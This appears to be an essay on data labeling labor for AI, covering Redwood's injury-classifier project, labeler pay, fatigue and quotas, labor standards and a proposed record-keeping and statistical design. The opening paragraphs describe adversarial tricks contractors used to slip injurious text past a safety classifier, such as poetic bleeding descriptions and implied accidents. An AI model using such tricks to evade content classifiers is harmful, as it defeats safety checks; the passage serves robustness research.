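Instructions also shaped the examples that contractors wrote. Their task was to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler, posting as dmz, says that Redwood can't blame the contractors for staying close to the border between injurious and non-injurious text, because the instructions encouraged this. One of his colleagues used the same tools to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier still failed to flag it.

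Many contractors also reused a few successful tricks. Surge AI, which had chosen contractors for their creative writing skills and patience, mentions poetic descriptions of bleeding and stories that imply an accident without describing it among these tricks. Retraining the classifier more often would have forced contractors to find new tricks. More time or pay alone might have produced more examples of the same kind.

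### What Redwood recorded about time and pay

Redwood carefully tracked how long contractors spent rewriting snippets, because it used that time to judge how hard the classifier was to fool. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. With Redwood's editing tool, the average time per successful example rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 against the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, and contractors said the work was much more frustrating.

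Contractors did not know which version of the classifier they were attacking. Each attacked them in a random order over 14 days, switching every day, which made it less likely that practice or tiredness would favor one version. The same design would suit a study of fatigue, but Ziegler and colleagues don't report how long ordinary labels took, how long people worked without a break, or whether their accuracy changed.

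The researchers also don't know the labelers' hourly pay, because a third party handled it. Redwood estimated that labeling 30,000 snippets would cost about $10,000, or 33 cents each, but that is the price to the client, not the labelers' wage. The project therefore provides good evidence that instructions affect labels, but almost none about the effects of pay or fatigue.

### Less disclosure and more judging by models

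Large AI developers often disclose less about their labelers than Redwood did. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, writes that these companies usually don't name the firms that supply their data workers. The Dutch research group SOMO identified at least 30 suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that researchers know far too little about the working arrangements and psychological strain of people who try to provoke harmful outputs.

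Models now also do some of the judging, as GPT-4o did for Tulu 3's preference comparisons, so a description of the human labelers may cover only part of how the data was labeled.

Labelers may also use a model without telling their employer. In an investigation from 2023 and 2024, Dias found Brazilians checking political posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to evaluate 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. They earned about 10 cents a post, and often were not paid at all. Some used ChatGPT because they lacked time and adequate guidelines. A client could then mistake a model's errors for independent human judgments, and would have no record of which labels to recheck.

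### What the standards ask for

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, advises developers to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot before a project starts and give workers tested instructions. Developers are not required to follow this advice.

UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, published protocols for content moderation in June 2025. They call for limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages and mental health support. The protocols don't bind employers that haven't agreed to them. The Data Labelers Association, an African workers' group founded in 2025, has written a code of conduct that would let workers opt out of explicit content.

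GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) focuses on algorithmic management, the use of software and worker data to assign, monitor and evaluate work. It draws on over 35 expert interviews and three group consultations. One interviewee described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and another said moderators couldn't skip any item in their queue. The report recommends that companies explain their metrics, set quotas after consulting workers and let people review automated decisions. These recommendations are not binding, and GIZ found no law specific to data work or content moderation.

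The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has more legal force, and member states must write it into national law by December 2, 2026. It treats platform workers as employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. It requires human oversight of automated decisions and prohibits automated systems that put workers under undue pressure, but it sets no maximum number of items per hour and no minimum rate of pay. It covers only work performed in the EU, so it wouldn't protect a moderator in Nairobi. IHRB also points out that the directive was not written specifically for outsourced moderation, and it may not apply to firms that employ moderators in an ordinary office.

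The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, held its first standard-setting discussion on platform work in 2025 and scheduled another for 2026. Delegates disagreed about whether rules on algorithms were within the organization's remit. A separate draft convention prepared for the International Trade Union Confederation would prevent quotas from interfering with rest but has no legal force. An official convention would bind only countries that ratified it, which can seriously limit its reach. According to IHRB, the United States, China and Kenya had not ratified the organization's 2019 convention on workplace violence and harassment by June 2025.

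The table gives the strongest support for each rule, which isn't necessarily the reason its supporters give.

| Rule | Proposed by | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a living wage | Partnership on AI, UNI Global Union | Fairness; higher pay improved accuracy on some tasks but not others |
| Run a pilot and test the instructions | Partnership on AI | Accuracy; full rules helped people judge wheelchair access |
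| Limit exposure to traumatic material | UNI Global Union | Workers' health |
| Let workers opt out of explicit content | Data Labelers Association | Workers' health |
| Provide mental health support | UNI Global Union | Workers' health |
| End unrealistic quotas | UNI Global Union | Accuracy, from tests on headlines and faces; reports of strain |
| Consult workers about quotas | GIZ | Fairness |
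| Protect rest from quotas | Draft trade union convention | Workers' health; indirect evidence on accuracy from airport screeners |
| Prohibit undue pressure from software | EU directive | Workers' health |
| Presume that platform workers are employees | EU directive | Fairness |
| Explain metrics and let people review decisions | EU directive, GIZ | Fairness |

A rule such as a limit on exposure is worth adopting if it prevents trauma, even if it doesn't make labels more accurate. But an employer shouldn't assume that following these rules will correct its labels, because a well-paid, well-rested labeler with a vague definition of injury would still make systematic errors.

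### The case for quotas and low rates

Employers have reasons to want fast, cheap labels. At Redwood's estimated price, two labels for each of 100,000 test snippets would cost about $67,000. Ziegler told Filan that this part of the project was "kind of expensive", and that testing four filtered systems separately would have required four times as many labels. Redwood instead labeled one set of unfiltered snippets and used a statistical correction to estimate how often each system would fail.

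Slower work doesn't always improve quality enough to justify its cost. In the planet-hunting experiment, paying by the minute cost about 41% more per light curve than paying per curve, but reduced the share of missed dips by only about 4 percentage points. In content moderation, slower review can leave harmful posts online longer. Quotas also let employers predict how many people they need and notice when someone has stopped working.

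More labels can also be more useful than better ones. Suppose a developer has $10,000, pays labelers $20 an hour, and wants to find harmful outputs, which make up 2% of the total. Quick labelers take 20 seconds per output and miss 20% of the harmful ones, while careful labelers take 60 seconds and miss 10%. For simplicity, assume neither group labels harmless outputs as harmful.

| | Quick labels | Careful labels |
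|---|---|---|
| Outputs labeled | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful outputs found | 1,440 | 540 |
| Estimated share of harmful outputs | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 95% margin from sampling | ±0.08 points | ±0.15 points |

A developer collecting training examples would do better with quick labels, provided the missed outputs weren't all of one kind. Quick labels would be worse for measuring safety, because the larger sample would make the developer more confident in an estimate further from the true rate of 2%.

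The developer could combine the two by spending a tenth of the budget on careful second labels, which would pay for 3,000 of them and leave enough for 81,000 quick ones. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 60 harmful outputs, so the developer should sample more heavily from outputs that a classifier flags as suspicious, while still including some of the others. It could then weight each result to correct for its chance of selection.

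Competition makes it hard for an outsourcing firm to slow down unless its rivals do too. According to Dias, SOMO found that a single technology company can account for 48% of a data work firm's profits. Large clients also use several suppliers and can move work to the cheapest. Scale AI defends platform work as a flexible way to earn money on demand, and Appen says it introduced fair pay rates in 2025. A client could ask every supplier to base its price on the same minimum time per item, so that a firm wouldn't lose the contract for giving labelers that time.

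### What a labeling project should record

Workers' accounts can reveal a problem but are often too imprecise to measure it. A moderator in Colombia told the labor rights group Equidem, whose investigator wrote the IHRB commentary, that a normal shift meant 700 to 1,000 cases at 7 to 12 seconds each. Yet even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Timestamps would show whether the moderator had long gaps between cases or other duties, or whether one of the figures is wrong.

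To measure systematic error, a project would need these details for every label:

| Record | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Labeler and item | An anonymous code for the person, the item's topic and length, and the version of the rules |
| Time per item | When the item appeared, when the person answered, and any inactive time |
| Position in session | Items and minutes since the last break, total time that day, and labels given so far in the project |
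| Pay scheme | Hourly or piece rate, bonuses, penalties, unpaid overruns, and any time limit or quota |
| Prior exposure | Amount and type of disturbing material seen that hour, that week and since starting the job |
| Original answer | The first label, "Unsure" answers, skipped items and later corrections |
| Model assistance | Any suggestion the labeler saw, and whether they answered before seeing it |
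| Trusted answer | For a sample of ordinary and borderline items, the answer of experts with ample time |

The project could then estimate how a condition changes both discrimination and the threshold. Let t be +½ for a harmful item and −½ for an acceptable one, and let x be the condition, such as hours since the last break:

P(label is "harmful") = Φ((d₀ + d₁x)t − (c₀ + c₁x))

Here d₀ and c₀ are the labeler's discrimination and threshold right after a break. A negative d₁ means discrimination falls as the hours pass, and a positive c₁ means the threshold rises and misses become more common. The estimate should allow for differences between labelers and between items, because the slowest people may also get the hardest queue.

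The project should also randomize the order of items and, where possible, the time limit, pay scheme or timing of breaks, because the records alone can't show that a condition caused the errors.

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 16% to 20% would take about 1,440 independent judgments of known harmful items under each condition. With 25 regular labelers, that is 58 judgments each per condition, a tiny share of the 19,000 labels that Redwood's main contractors each gave on average. The test would need somewhat more judgments if the condition's effect varied widely between labelers.

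Many employers already collect part of this information. GIZ lists speed, accuracy, volume, idle time and break time among the data they collect, along with webcam footage and keystrokes. A study of label error doesn't need the footage or keystrokes. Records of exposure can be sensitive, and people who expect a penalty for slow answers may rush or invent activity to look busy. The project should therefore give researchers coded records, keep individual results out of decisions about pay and dismissal, and tell labelers what it collects and why.
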